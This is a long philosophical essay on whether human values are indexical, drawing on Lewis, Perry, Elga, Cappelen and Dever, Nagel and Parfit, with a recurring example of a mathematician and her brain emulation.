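# Are human values indexical? How far what people value depends on who, where and when they are

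## What it means for a value to be indexical

An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. A value is indexical if what it is directed at depends in the same way on who holds it, where and when. Some human values are indexical, such as wanting to survive or wanting a toothache to be over now. Each is about a particular person or moment, so another person with the same wish would want something different to happen.

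Suppose that a mathematician, Ana, has spent years on a proof, and that engineers scan her brain and use the scan to build a computer model detailed enough to think and act as she would. The model is an emulation, and Ana is its original. Both have the same thought, "I want to finish my proof". But "I" refers to whoever is thinking it, so if the emulation finishes the proof, it gets what it wanted and Ana, strictly speaking, does not. If both had wanted only that somebody prove the theorem, the emulation's proof would have given them both what they wanted.

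How much of what people value is like wanting to finish the proof oneself, and how much is like wanting somebody to finish it? The answer bears on whether a copy could act for the person it came from. It also bears on older questions, such as whether anyone can defend caring more about her own pain than a stranger's, or more about tomorrow's pain than yesterday's, and whether she would still do so after thinking it over. Ordinary language is a poor guide because nearly every report of a desire begins with "I want", and that "I" only identifies who has the desire. The relevant "I" is part of what the person wants, as in "I want it to be the case that I finish the proof".

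### Centred worlds and the marker test

In decision theory, to value something is to rank possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way that things might go, past and future included. Someone who wants rain ranks rainy worlds above dry ones. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) showed that this account doesn't fit every desire. He used a character borrowed from the philosopher John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens who is lost in a university library and wants to find his way out. Lewis imagined a world with several lost amnesiacs, each of whom fits everything Lingens knows about himself. Some of them escape and the others never do. Lewis said that Lingens wants to live in that world "as one of its winners, but not as one of its losers". Lingens wants to be in the position of some of its inhabitants, but has no view of the world as a whole.

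W. V. Quine had found the same problem in the case of a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to get on to a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat safe on a roof and another just like it in the dog's jaws, so those worlds seem to belong both to what the cat wants and to what it fears. Quine considered solving this by marking a point in the world, though he did not adopt the idea in the end. A centred world is a possible world with a marked person and time, which stand for "me" and "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares the mark to the "you are here" arrow on a map, but cautions that the arrow has to pick out which individual one is, and not just a place or a date.

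A value is non-indexical if a function U(w) can represent it, with one number for each world w. It is indexical if representing it requires a function U(w, i, t), whose number also depends on which person i and time t are marked in that world. (Lewis treated the wanter as a momentary stage of a person, so he didn't need to mark the time separately, but it is easier to write the two apart.) Lewis noted that very little else in decision theory has to change. Probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds instead of worlds, and together they guide action as before. A desire that requires the mark is a *de se* desire, which is about oneself as oneself, not merely about someone who happens to be oneself.

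To test whether a value is indexical, we can take two worlds and note which one it ranks higher, then change which person or time is marked while leaving both worlds unchanged. If the ranking changes for some pair of worlds, the value is indexical.

Suppose Ana has one rival, Ben, and there is a single prize for the proof. Ana wins it in one world, and Ben wins it in the other.

| What the holder wants | Mark on Ana | Mark on Ben |
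| --- | --- | --- |
| "I win" | Ana's win ranks higher | Ben's win ranks higher |
| "Ana wins" | Ana's win ranks higher | Ana's win ranks higher |
| "Someone wins" | the two worlds tie | the two worlds tie |

Whether "I win" is true depends on which person is marked as "I", while "Ana wins" has the same truth value whoever is marked. If Ana and Ben are competing for a prize and each values "I win", they have the same utility function U(w, i, t), where w is the world, i the person and t the time. They are at odds because this function ranks worlds by whether person i wins, and i is a different person for each of them. If they both wanted Ana to win, they would agree about who should get the prize.

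As long as Ana knows that she is Ana, her behaviour would not reveal whether she wants "I win" or "Ana wins", because she would work equally hard either way. *Selfless Desires* (Nolan, 2005) describes a case where that kind of knowledge is missing. Two amnesiacs, D and E, wake up in identical hospital wards. Each learns that he is one of the two and that D has hours of painful surgery ahead, and each wishes not to be D. In a sense they share the wish, but only E gets what he wished for. Neither wishes that D were not D, which would be absurd. Copying Ana would also separate her two possible desires. An emulation that wanted "Ana wins", with the name still referring to the original, would cheer her on, while one that wanted "I win" would enter the competition itself.

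The test misses one unusual kind of preference that needs the mark. Somebody might prefer being Ben to being Ana by the same margin however the world goes. Moving the mark then shifts all the numbers by the same amount, so no ranking changes. Such a preference would hardly ever affect a choice, because no act turns Ana into Ben.

The mark for time works in the same way. When Lewis wrote, he still had a round of graduate admissions to get through, and he looked forward to an evening by the fire when he could think "Thank goodness that's over", a phrase he took from the logician Arthur Prior. He had known the chore's dates all along, so he would be pleased then that they were past. Suppose the chore falls on Monday in one world and on Wednesday in another. If the mark is on Tuesday, only the Monday world satisfies the wish that the chore be over now, but if the mark is on Thursday, both worlds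 do, so the wish favours neither.

Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, finds that philosophers have written a good deal about indexical belief and very little about indexical preference. Spohn imagines someone who on 1 November puts a utility of 10 on getting $100 in a week, on 8 November. The next day she still puts 10 on getting $100 in a week, but she now puts 11 on getting it on 8 November, because that is only six days off. Her preferences change every day if they are stated with dates, but stay the same if they are stated with "from now". Spohn denies that either way of stating them is more basic, since a dated desire can lead to an indexical one and the reverse. A person may want to attend a meeting at noon and get up when she realises that it is now noon, or she may feel hungry now, see that it is noon, and so want to eat at noon.

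The value someone places on a future payment can change, though, without changing how they rank it against other payments. Under what economists call exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces a payment's value by the same proportion. Any two future payments then keep their order as the days pass, so the marker test shows no change while both are still in the future. If impatience grows as a payment gets close, the order can reverse, and the test then shows a change.

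Lewis held that every desire is *de se*. On his account, a saintly crusader who wants a world without avoidable misery wants to have the property of living in such a world, much as a snob wants to have the property of living in a better part of town. Even if he is right, the word "indexical" still distinguishes some values from others, because the marker test separates the two men. Either everyone in a world has the property the crusader wants or no one does, so moving the mark from one inhabitant to another doesn't change his ranking, whereas the snob's ranking depends on whose house has the mark.

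Nolan thinks that Lewis misdescribes the crusader, because wanting there to be no suffering is different from wanting not to share a world with it, which Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness". Nolan would much rather that his parents had stayed together, happy and childless, than that kidnappers had tortured them to death six months before his conception. He exists in neither of those worlds, so he can't be marked in either. Nolan seems to be right, but the account is easy to repair. A non-indexical value is a function of worlds alone, so it can rank worlds that never contained the valuer. This doesn't help with a man who wishes that he had never been born, because his wish is about himself as himself, and he isn't there to be marked in the worlds that would satisfy it.

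### How indexical a value is

So far a value either depends on the mark or does not. Most people, though, care about themselves and about others too, and the interesting question is in what proportion. A simple formula makes this a matter of degree:

U(w, i) = s × (the welfare of i in w) + (the sum of everyone else's welfare in w)

Here s is the self-weight: how many units of a stranger's welfare a person counts as equal to one unit of her own. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

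U(w, i) = (s − 1) × (the welfare of i in w) + (the total welfare in w)

The total is the same wherever the mark is placed. Only the other term is indexical, and it is zero when s is exactly 1.

Suppose that winning the prize would be worth 10 units of welfare to Ana and 15 to Ben, who needs the money more, and that both have a self-weight of 2. With the mark on Ana, her win scores 20 and Ben's scores 15. With the mark on Ben, her win scores 10 and his scores 30, so each prefers to win. If the self-weight is reduced to 1.2, Ana scores her own win at 12 and Ben's at 15, and agrees that he should have the prize. Her value is still indexical, but the indexical part is too small to change this choice. In general, if two people share a self-weight s greater than 1, they disagree about which of them should get a good when the ratio of its worth to one and its worth to the other lies between 1/s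 and s. That range is 0.5 to 2 for a self-weight of 2, and about 0.83 to 1.2 for a self-weight of 1.2.

In the formula, "selfless" could describe a self-weight of either 1 or 0. Someone with a self-weight of 1 counts herself as one person among many, so her value is not indexical. Someone with a self-weight of 0 gives her own welfare no weight. Her self-denial is as indexical as greed, because if the mark moved from her to her neighbour, the neighbour's welfare would drop out of the sum instead of hers. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post that ties indexicality to emulation, places the truly selfless altruist at the non-indexical extreme, which is correct only if "selfless" means a self-weight of 1.

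The formula measures only how much weight a person gives themselves. It gives friends, children and strangers the same weight as one another, requires that one person's welfare be comparable with another's, and does not include time.

### Neighbouring ideas

People often confuse indexical values with five other things, most easily with selfishness. Amartya Sen described a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but who will not take it himself. He is not holding back to spare the other guests discomfort, since he would accept the same chair from his host. Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se*, restates the case in Lewis's terms. He makes Sen the guest and compares two thoughts, "I take the most comfortable chair" and "the 1998 Nobel prize winner in economics takes the most comfortable chair". Sen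 won that prize, so both thoughts describe the same man taking the same chair, yet Ferrante has no doubt that Sen would favour the second. He offers this as common sense rather than data. He also accepts that part of Sen's example needs no indexical, because taking a chair and being handed one are different events, which anybody can rank. The remaining preference is about oneself as oneself, but it is not selfish, since it keeps its holder out of the comfortable chair.

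*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) gives the converse case, an egomaniac who thinks that everyone, himself included, should work to make his happiness as great as possible. The goal favours him above everyone else, but he recommends the same goal to all of them. If Ben came to share it, Ben would work for the egomaniac's happiness and not for his own.

Agent-relative reasons are more closely related to indexical values. A reason is agent-relative if its full statement refers back to the person who has it, as "it would help my child" does for each parent. "It would relieve somebody's pain" states an agent-neutral reason. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit made the distinction central to modern ethics. Hájek and Pettit illustrate the structure with non-violence. A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they promote, may approve of a war that promises to end all wars. On the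 most extreme opposing view, what matters for each agent is that she commits no violence herself, whatever this does to the amount of violence in the world. That goal has the form U(w, i, t). Hájek and Pettit also distinguish versions that consider the agent's conduct at the moment of action from versions that consider her whole life, and these differ on whether t matters. But a reason counts in favour of an act, while a value is something a person holds, so someone can have one without the other. A utilitarian who recognises only neutral reasons may badly want to be the one who wins the prize, and a father may accept that he has a special reason to visit his own children without wanting to go.

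Partiality, caring more about some people or groups than about others, needs no indexical either. Hájek and Pettit point out that the good a consequentialist aims at can be as parochial as the prosperity of one country. Someone who wants Norway to prosper is partial to Norway, and a Swede could want the same and work for the same result. If both instead want "my country" to prosper, they compete, because each means a different country. Nolan's wish for his loved ones to do well even if he had never existed is also partial but not indexical. A commenter on the blog post *Where do selfish values come from?* made the same point about caring for a single person, which an agent who is not that person can do with a utility function that depends on the world alone.

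Indexical valuing is different from attachment to a particular. Being attached to a particular means valuing this very person or thing, so that a perfect duplicate would not do. Lewis opened his paper with the difference between wanting a cat named Bruce and wanting a cat but no cat in particular. Someone who wants Bruce himself to have a long and comfortable life is attached to a particular, but the wish has no "I" in it. Someone who just wants a cat most likely wants, as Lewis observed, to enjoy the company of some cat or other. Any cat will do, so there is no attachment, but the wish is indexical because the person wants to enjoy the cat's company themselves.

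The fifth confusion, between indexicality and holder-dependence, is harder to avoid because some people who write about holder-dependence use the word "indexical" for it. Holder-dependence is the fact that which values someone has depends on who they are, whatever those values are about. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that "my values" is indexical, since it refers to different values when different people say it, and that "human values" is effectively indexical too. If octopuses had become sapient and developed computers before humans did, their researchers would now be talking about "octopus values". Speakers also give the word "human" its meaning through the actual humans they encounter, and which humans those are depends on where and when the speakers live.

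Some philosophers hold that the word "good" has the same dependence. G. E. Moore gave the name subjectivism to the view that calling something good expresses the belief that one approves of it. Hájek and Pettit report that James Dreier defended a related view in 1990, on which "good" means in accord with the relevant standards, and the context of speech settles which standards those are. For simplicity, Hájek and Pettit take them to be the speaker's own. They are interested in how such accounts affect a proof by Lewis, and do not argue that the accounts are true. Lewis's proof is meant to show that a rational person's desire for a thing cannot in general equal her degree of belief that the thing is good. It assumes that "it is good" stands for one fixed proposition, whoever is thinking it and however her mind changes. If the proposition changes with the thinker's attitudes, the proof fails.

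An old objection to accounts of this type is that they make disagreement impossible. If Ana calls the prize good and Ben denies it, she has reported her approval and he his disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, perhaps by forming an attitude on bad information, so they still have something to argue about. This reply is only as strong as the assumption of similarity, so it may well work for Ana and Ben but would not help much with a human and a sapient octopus, the sort of pair in Taylor's example.

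Even if Taylor and Dreier are entirely right, it remains open whether what someone values refers to the valuer. In symbols, holder-dependence puts a label on the function and leaves its contents alone: the human's U(w) may differ from the octopus's U(w) although neither has an i in it. Ana's upbringing may have made her want there to be no suffering anywhere, and the octopus's history may have made it want clean seas everywhere, including in worlds where it never lived. When Ana calls the absence of suffering good, her sentence may, on Dreier's account, involve a reference to her standards. But what those standards favour is the absence of suffering, and not that the world should match her standards. (Taylor does think that some values are about their holder, on separate grounds that have to do with how nerves connect a brain to one body and not to another.)

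Agents with the same values can also want different things. On that first morning, Ana and her emulation have the same memories and standards, and they rank centred worlds by the same function U(w, i, t). Only i differs, so when each wants to be the one who finishes the proof, they want different outcomes.

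## Whether the word "I" can be removed from a desire

The marker test separates "I win" from "Ana wins", but it doesn't prove that anyone has a desire of the "I win" kind. When Ana says that she wants to finish the proof herself, she may want Ana, or the woman who found the key lemma, to finish it, and use "I" only as shorthand. If someone could rewrite every such desire as one about a named or described person, indexical values would be only a habit of speech.

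### Beliefs that need an "I"

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with each circuit. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess".

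Perry then tried to do without the "I". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we add that he believed "I am John Perry". If he had believed that he was de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it equally well. Descriptions have the same problem. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not even have been true of him, since he could have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. A belief about the right man isn't enough either. With mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he could have seen his own reflection, taken it for someone else, and truly said "He is making a mess". He would then have walked faster to catch up with the man instead of stopping.

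The word "now" is just as hard to replace. A professor believes all morning that his department meeting starts at noon, but at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up only when he realises that the meeting is starting now.

An earlier paper, *Frege on Demonstratives* (Perry 1977), makes the point with the example of a bear attack. If Perry and a companion both believe that a bear is about to attack Perry, Perry rolls up in a ball and keeps still, while the companion runs for help. They agree on the facts but act differently. If each of them instead thinks "A bear is about to attack me", their beliefs are about different people, yet both roll up.

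These cases are about belief, and they don't settle whether desires need an "I". The shopper might want only a clean floor, a desire with no "I" in it, and he would still have to work out that he was the one making the mess before he could do anything about it. Perry and his companion may both want Perry to live, and each does what he can to help. So someone could accept all this and still hold that people need "I" to work out how to act, but not to say what they care about.

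### From belief to desire

Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and reading more about the world wouldn't help, since they already know all the facts about it.

Haecceitists believe that two worlds could be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is which. They could say that the gods are ignorant of a fact about their world after all. There would be a second world exactly like the first, except that the gods have changed places, and neither god would know which of the two worlds was his. Lewis replied that even a god who knew this would still not know which of the two mountains in his world he was on.

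Now suppose that the gods want exactly the world they live in and no other. Their desires then cover every fact about the world, yet neither of them minds which god he is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than he did before, even though he would not want any new fact about the world to be true.

Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, is a less exotic example. Suppose he knows he is one of two lost men, one at Stanford who should go down and one in the Widener library at Harvard who should go up. If both men go down, the result is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Widener. Lewis remarked that these two possibilities are about 3,000 miles apart in the same world.

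In general form, with "unmarked" for any belief or desire that worlds alone can represent, the argument is:

1. Two agents can share all their unmarked beliefs and desires.
2. They can still have reason to act differently.
3. If they have reason to act differently, they differ in what they believe or in what they want.
4. So some of what people believe or want is centred.

Because the conclusion is worded "believe or want", a defender of unmarked values can accept it by holding that all beliefs are centred and no desires are. To rule this out, we need a case where someone's action depends on who he thinks he is, in a way that no wish about a named or described person would explain.

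### Dr. Evil

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, describes such a person. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has made a duplicate of him, "Dup", and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. The Force will torture Dup unless he goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes.

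Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, since for all he can tell he is Dup. Elga was interested in what Dr. Evil should believe, but the case also shows something about what he must want. Suppose he wants Dr. Evil not to suffer, where the name refers to the man on the moon. The Force can't reach that man, so the threat doesn't affect anything he cares about, and he should refuse however likely he thinks it is that he is Dup. Suppose instead that he wants nobody with his memories to suffer. He should then surrender out of concern for his duplicates, but Elga's Dr. Evil has no such concern. Before the letter comes, he says, "I don't care what happens to any duplicates." If a man like that surrenders, it is because he wants not to be tortured himself.

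A cleverer description can't replace "I" either. "The man reading this letter" fits both of them. "The man on the moon" fits only one, but he doesn't know whether he is that one. He could give himself a private name, "Zed", and want Zed to be safe, but he can introduce the name only by thinking "Zed is me". If he forgot that, the letter would stop frightening him.

The stakes determine how confident he must be that he is Dup before he should surrender. Suppose he values torture at −100, destroying the Earth at +10 and surrendering at 0, and that refusing gains him nothing if he is Dup. If p is his probability of being Dup, he should surrender when 100p is greater than 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

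Elga argues that p should be one half. He imagines that researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. If it lands heads, only Al wakes up, and if it lands tails, only the duplicate does. According to Elga, whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the toss, so he should still give heads a probability of 10%. Now suppose both wake up whatever the result. By the same reasoning, heads should stay at 10% if one of them learns "either I am Al and it was heads, or I am the duplicate and it was tails". It should also stay at 10% if he learns "I am Al", because the duplication happened in the same way on either result. These two probabilities can be equal only if, given tails, he is as likely to be Al as the duplicate. The toss has no bearing on who he is, so he is also equally likely to be either one overall.

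An opponent can say that Al remembers being Al, that he should trust his memory, and that if he is the only one to wake up, he should conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga thinks this is absurd, because Al would know before going to sleep that whoever woke up would reach the same conclusion. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that rules like Elga's confuse uncertainty with risk, because having no idea which of two people you are differs from having an even chance of being each. Elga himself was uneasy that Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences, each due to be tortured if it surrenders. The Force could then respond by creating thousands of such brains itself.

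None of this much weakens the point about desire. With the stakes above, 9% is enough, and a man who has no definite probability but can't rule out being Dup still has something to fear. The assumption that people would be afraid in his position is less secure. Nobody has run the experiment, and the only evidence is how we expect to feel on reading the letter. Still, I-thoughts seem to matter there in a way that concern for a named man would not.

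### The sceptics

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Magidor, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), think philosophers have greatly exaggerated the importance of first-person thoughts. Stokke separates two claims that these sceptics attack. One is that people can't act intentionally without thoughts about themselves as themselves. The other is that we must change the ordinary theory of belief and desire to account for such thoughts, for instance by replacing worlds with centred worlds.

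Sceptics leave the ordinary theory alone mainly because other words behave like "I". Suppose a reader longs to meet George Orwell but doesn't know that this is Eric Blair's pen name. She sits opposite Blair on a train and carries on reading her newspaper. If she had jumped up, "she believed that Orwell was sitting there" would explain it, but "she believed that Blair was sitting there" would not, although both are about the same man. Nobody infers that thoughts about Orwell need a special kind of content. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever say that Perry's cases show only that other terms can't replace "I" in explanations of action. Morgan (2023) illustrates the sceptical view with the mammals native to Wyoming or France. They have important things in common, such as warm blood and live young, but only because they are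 mammals. Likewise, "I"-thoughts may have in common only what all thoughts do.

On this diagnosis, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises. Two people can share every belief that a set of worlds can represent and still differ in what they believe. This happens when only one of them knows that Blair is Orwell, and the difference need not be centred.

An encyclopedia entry on Orwell would cure the reader's ignorance, though, while no encyclopedia would help the gods. In Perry's similar example, two lost campers trust the same guidebook and could agree on the truth of every sentence in it, yet they disagree about where they are. The sceptic can insist that "I am the god on the tallest mountain" is one more identity statement that refers to a single thing in two ways. That may be right, but only one of the gods can think it and be right, whereas anyone can correctly think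 that Orwell was Blair.

One can accept this without accepting centred contents. Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state of mind in which they believe it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state and will look in their own carts, but each believes something about a different person. Anyone can believe that John Perry is making a mess, but only John Perry can believe it by being in that state. Perry therefore rejects the assumption that people who have reason to act differently must differ in what they believe or want, since they may differ only in the state of mind in which they believe or want it. Lewis preferred to say that the shoppers all believe the same thing, which is true of some of them and false of others. He granted that Perry's scheme works as well as his own, but found it needlessly complicated. The choice matters little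 for values, since either account allows Ana and her emulation to share a wish that different events would satisfy.

### Whether action needs an "I"

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) also deny that anyone needs an "I" to act. They point out that successfully explaining one action without indexicals is enough to refute the claim that action requires them. In their stock example, a man named François believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if François takes cover. François takes cover. The explanation uses his name throughout. They suggest that it works because the outcome François intends happens to be one he can bring about. If he had intended that Ana take cover, he would not have moved.

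The same idea explains the bear example. Perry and his companion believe the same things and both want Perry to live, but Perry is in a position to roll up and his companion is in a position to run for help. On this account, a difference in action doesn't have to come from a difference in belief or desire, because it can also come from a difference in what each person can do.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez answered in his book *Understanding "I"* (2017). As Cappelen and Dever describe his argument in a review, an explanation doesn't capture an agent's reasoning if someone could have all the attitudes it lists and still not act. A man could have all of François's attitudes and stay where he was because he didn't realise that he was François, so the explanation leaves something out. This is a high standard, and explanations that contain an "I" may not meet it either, since a person who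 thinks "I am in danger" and wants to be safe may still freeze. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry returned to what he had meant by "essential indexicals" in the 1970s and maintained that, in that sense, there are some.

The sceptics seem to me to have more difficulty with "now" than with "I". François's brain is connected to François's body all his life, so his desires can move the right body without his having to think "I". No fixed connection can make someone act at the right time without thinking "now", because the time keeps changing. If the professor's beliefs and desires are the same at eleven as at noon, something else must explain why he gets up at noon. A sceptic might say that an internal clock prompts him, but if the clock ran fast he would leave early, and it would be natural to say that he was wrong about what time it was.

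Cappelen and Dever could be right about action without settling what people value, because they need only show that an agent like François is possible. If someone duplicated François and sent him Dr. Evil's letter, he would still want François to be safe and would ignore the threat to the duplicate, even if he suspected that he was the duplicate. I would guess that most people with that suspicion would not ignore the threat.

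The latest exchange is about whether anyone else can have one's "I"-thoughts. Suppose Ben tells Ana "You are in danger" and she thinks "I am in danger". Bermúdez holds that people can share such thoughts, and that "you" can express them as readily as "I". In *Asymmetries between 'you' and 'I'*, Valente (2026) develops an argument that they are private, based on what psychological explanation requires. To illustrate the difficulty, Ana's thought makes her hide while Ben's makes him shout, so it is unclear how a shared thought could explain what either does. Bermúdez calls the argument ingenious in his reply. Neither man treats "I" as a mere abbreviation. If Bermúdez is right about sharing, it seems an emulation could want for Ana exactly what she wants for herself, by thinking "you" where she thinks "I". If the thoughts are private, it could only want something that the same events would satisfy.

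### Three ways to refer to oneself

People need names for themselves as well as "I". In *The Essential Non-Indexical*, Salje adds a third god to Lewis's two, one who can't identify himself with anyone he thinks of in non-indexical terms. If he heard that the god on the third mountain was in danger, he could not connect the news with his wish to survive. Ana, by contrast, can think of herself as "I", by name, or under some description, and before she is copied, these all refer to the same woman.

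Suppose Ana's wish for "my survival" takes only one of these forms and her emulation inherits it unchanged. In the table, the emulation is treated as a different person from Ana, which many philosophers would dispute, and the name "Ana" still refers to the original. In the last column, someone threatens to delete the emulation unless it abandons the proof. Ana and the emulation both hear the threat, and neither can tell whether she is the original or the emulation.

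Giving in does not prove that the wish is indexical, because someone who wanted everybody with Ana's memories to survive would also give in. The two wishes lead to different choices once Ana knows that she is the original. She will still make sacrifices to save the emulation if she wants everybody with her memories to survive, but not if her only wish is "I survive".

| Form of the wish | What Ana wants | What the emulation wants | Response to the threat when neither knows which she is |
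| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description that fits only the original: "the woman born in Porto in 1990 survives" | Ana survives | Ana survives | Refuses |
| Description that fits both: "everyone who remembers finding the key lemma survives" | Both survive | Both survive | Gives in |
| Name: "Ana survives" | Ana survives | Ana survives | Refuses |
| Indexical: "I survive" | Ana survives | The emulation survives | Gives in, if she thinks it likely enough that she is the emulation |

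## Whether favouring oneself and the present can be defended

In Elga's example, Dr. Evil fears his own torture but doesn't mind his duplicate's, although both would hurt equally. Few people go that far, but most would rather a pain happened to somebody else, and would rather it was in the past than still to come. Having such preferences doesn't justify them. The two preferences are worth considering together because the best-known argument against favouring oneself while treating all times alike depends on how similar "I" is to "now".

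### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that from the point of view of the universe, nobody's good counts for more than anyone else's. A reasonable person who takes that viewpoint will aim for the greatest happiness overall. Yet Sidgwick also thought it reasonable for each person to aim for her own greatest happiness. His reason, quoted in Dufner's *Subjective Prudential Value* (2011), was that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". He did not see how anyone could prove that people should ignore this distinction when deciding what to aim for.

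The two principles conflict whenever Ana could do more good by letting Ben have the prize. Sidgwick could reconcile them only by supposing that something, perhaps a just God, ensures that doing right is always best for the person who does it, and he did not think ethics could establish that. He called the conflict the dualism of practical reason.

Sidgwick's egoist cares equally about every part of her life, so her values have the form U(w, i), which depends on who she is but not on what time it is. Sidgwick saw that it is odd to favour oneself but not the present. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses a passage in which Sidgwick imagines an egoist who asks why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's. Sidgwick wrote that it is just as fair to ask the egoist, "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" He thought the question was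 hard for followers of Hume, who believed that the lasting self is a fiction. He took it no further because he disagreed with Hume.

### Nagel on timeless and impersonal reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that egoism fails for the same reason as living for the moment. Suppose Ana will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Most people would agree that she has a reason to start learning it now, even if she doesn't feel like it. Nagel explained this by arguing that reasons are timeless, so a reason she will have later is already a reason to prepare. If she cared only about her present reasons, she would fail to see the present as one time among others that are equally real.

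He then made a parallel argument about people:

1. Ana's pain gives her a reason to stop it.
2. Ana is one person among others who are equally real, so she must be able to make the same judgement about her situation without saying which person she is.
3. Her first-person judgement that there is a reason to stop the pain can move her to act.
4. So the impersonal judgement must be able to move her too, whoever is in pain.
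5. So Ben's pain also gives her a reason to stop it.

Nagel thought that someone who accepts the first step but rejects the last is a solipsist in practice, whatever she says she believes about other people.

The main objection is to the fourth step. "Each person has a reason to stop her own pain" is already an impersonal statement. An egoist can accept it and be as sure of Ben's pain as he is. She can then agree that he has a reason to take an aspirin without agreeing that she has any reason to fetch him one. Nagel later accepted that some reasons are agent-relative, as Parfit notes.

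But if an egoist can give this answer, so can someone who cares only about what she wants now. Her principle, "At each time, a person has reason to pursue what she wants at that time", doesn't mention any particular time either. Ana could accept it, have no doubt that next month will come, and still see no reason to open an Italian grammar until she felt like it.

### Parfit's appeal to full relativity

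Parfit turned this excuse into an argument against the self-interest theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would make her own life go best, with all times in it counting equally. One rival is impartial benevolence, which has the form U(w). The other is the present-aim theory, which says that what Ana has most reason to do depends on what she wants or values when she acts, and so has the form U(w, i, t). Parfit favours a critical version of this theory in which irrational desires don't count, and he assumes that the agent knows the facts and is thinking clearly.

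His argument, which he calls the appeal to full relativity, runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-interest theorist must hold that a reason can belong to one person and to nobody else.
2. "I" refers to a person in the same way that "now" refers to a time, and anyone who is deciding what to do is deciding what to do now.
3. So if a reason can belong to one person only, it can belong to that person at one time only.
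4. The self-interest theorist denies this, because she holds that a person's reasons extend over her whole life.
5. So she should either let reasons depend on the time as well or stop letting them depend on the person.

A self-interest theorist favours herself over other people but does not favour the present over other times in her life. Utilitarians and present-aim theorists can each attack her with an argument she has used against the other. If a utilitarian asks why she cares more about one small part of the world, she can reply that her point of view is her own, not the world's. A present-aim theorist can then say that her point of view is also her present one.

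Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares less about a pain the further off it is and would choose ten hours of agony next year over one hour today. The obvious criticism is that the pain will hurt just as much next year. Parfit agrees that this is the best objection to Proximus. But a pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's, so the self-interest theorist can't use this objection without giving up her own view that it is rational to favour oneself.

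The second premise is the weak one. Parfit admits that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal, and that times don't otherwise resemble people. He supports the conclusion separately by arguing that reasons do lapse. Suppose that Ana longed to live in a lighthouse at age nine and had lost all interest by twelve. If a good life consists of fulfilled desires and all times count equally, she has some reason to move into a lighthouse today, which hardly anyone would accept. But the example doesn't affect a self-interest theorist who measures a life by its pleasures and pains, so Parfit needs the case of Proximus to argue against her.

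The present-aim theory tells a person to act on what he cares about now, which can include his future, though it is easy to mistake for advice to live for the moment. Parfit imagines being in agony that will end for ever in a minute. He can press a button that stops it at once, but the agony will then return shortly afterwards and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about how he felt at that instant would press the button, but a present-aim theorist who now cares about the next fifty years, as nearly everybody does, would not.

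Parfit also doesn't conclude that favouring oneself is irrational. He thinks it plausible that people may care more about what happens to them, because their relation to their own feelings is more direct than to anyone else's. They may care more about what is happening to them now for a similar reason. He points out that someone with a ghastly job to do can complain in two similar ways. She knew somebody had to do it but wishes it weren't her, or she knew she had to do it sometime but wishes it weren't now.

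Parfit denies that concern for oneself must always come first. He describes choosing a painful death that will save several other people, when he knows that he could have let them die and lived happily without remorse. A self-interest theorist has to call this choice irrational. Parfit thinks a desire to save them is at least as rational as a desire to live, and says the same of a composer who cares most about writing a masterpiece. He would permit a wide range of values for the self-weight without requiring any of them, whereas the self-interest theorist rules out any value low enough for other concerns to outweigh one's own interests.

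### Compensation

David Brink's defence of the self-interest theory begins with the weakest point in Parfit's analogy between people and times. If Ana has a tooth drilled on Monday to spare herself a year of toothache, she is compensated for the pain because she also gets the benefit. If she suffered to spare Ben a year of toothache, nothing would compensate her. So there is a reason to treat people and times differently, even if the words "I" and "now" are alike. Ana may count Ben's pains for less because his life is separate from hers, but that reason doesn't apply to her own toothache next year, which is as much a part of her life as Monday's drilling.

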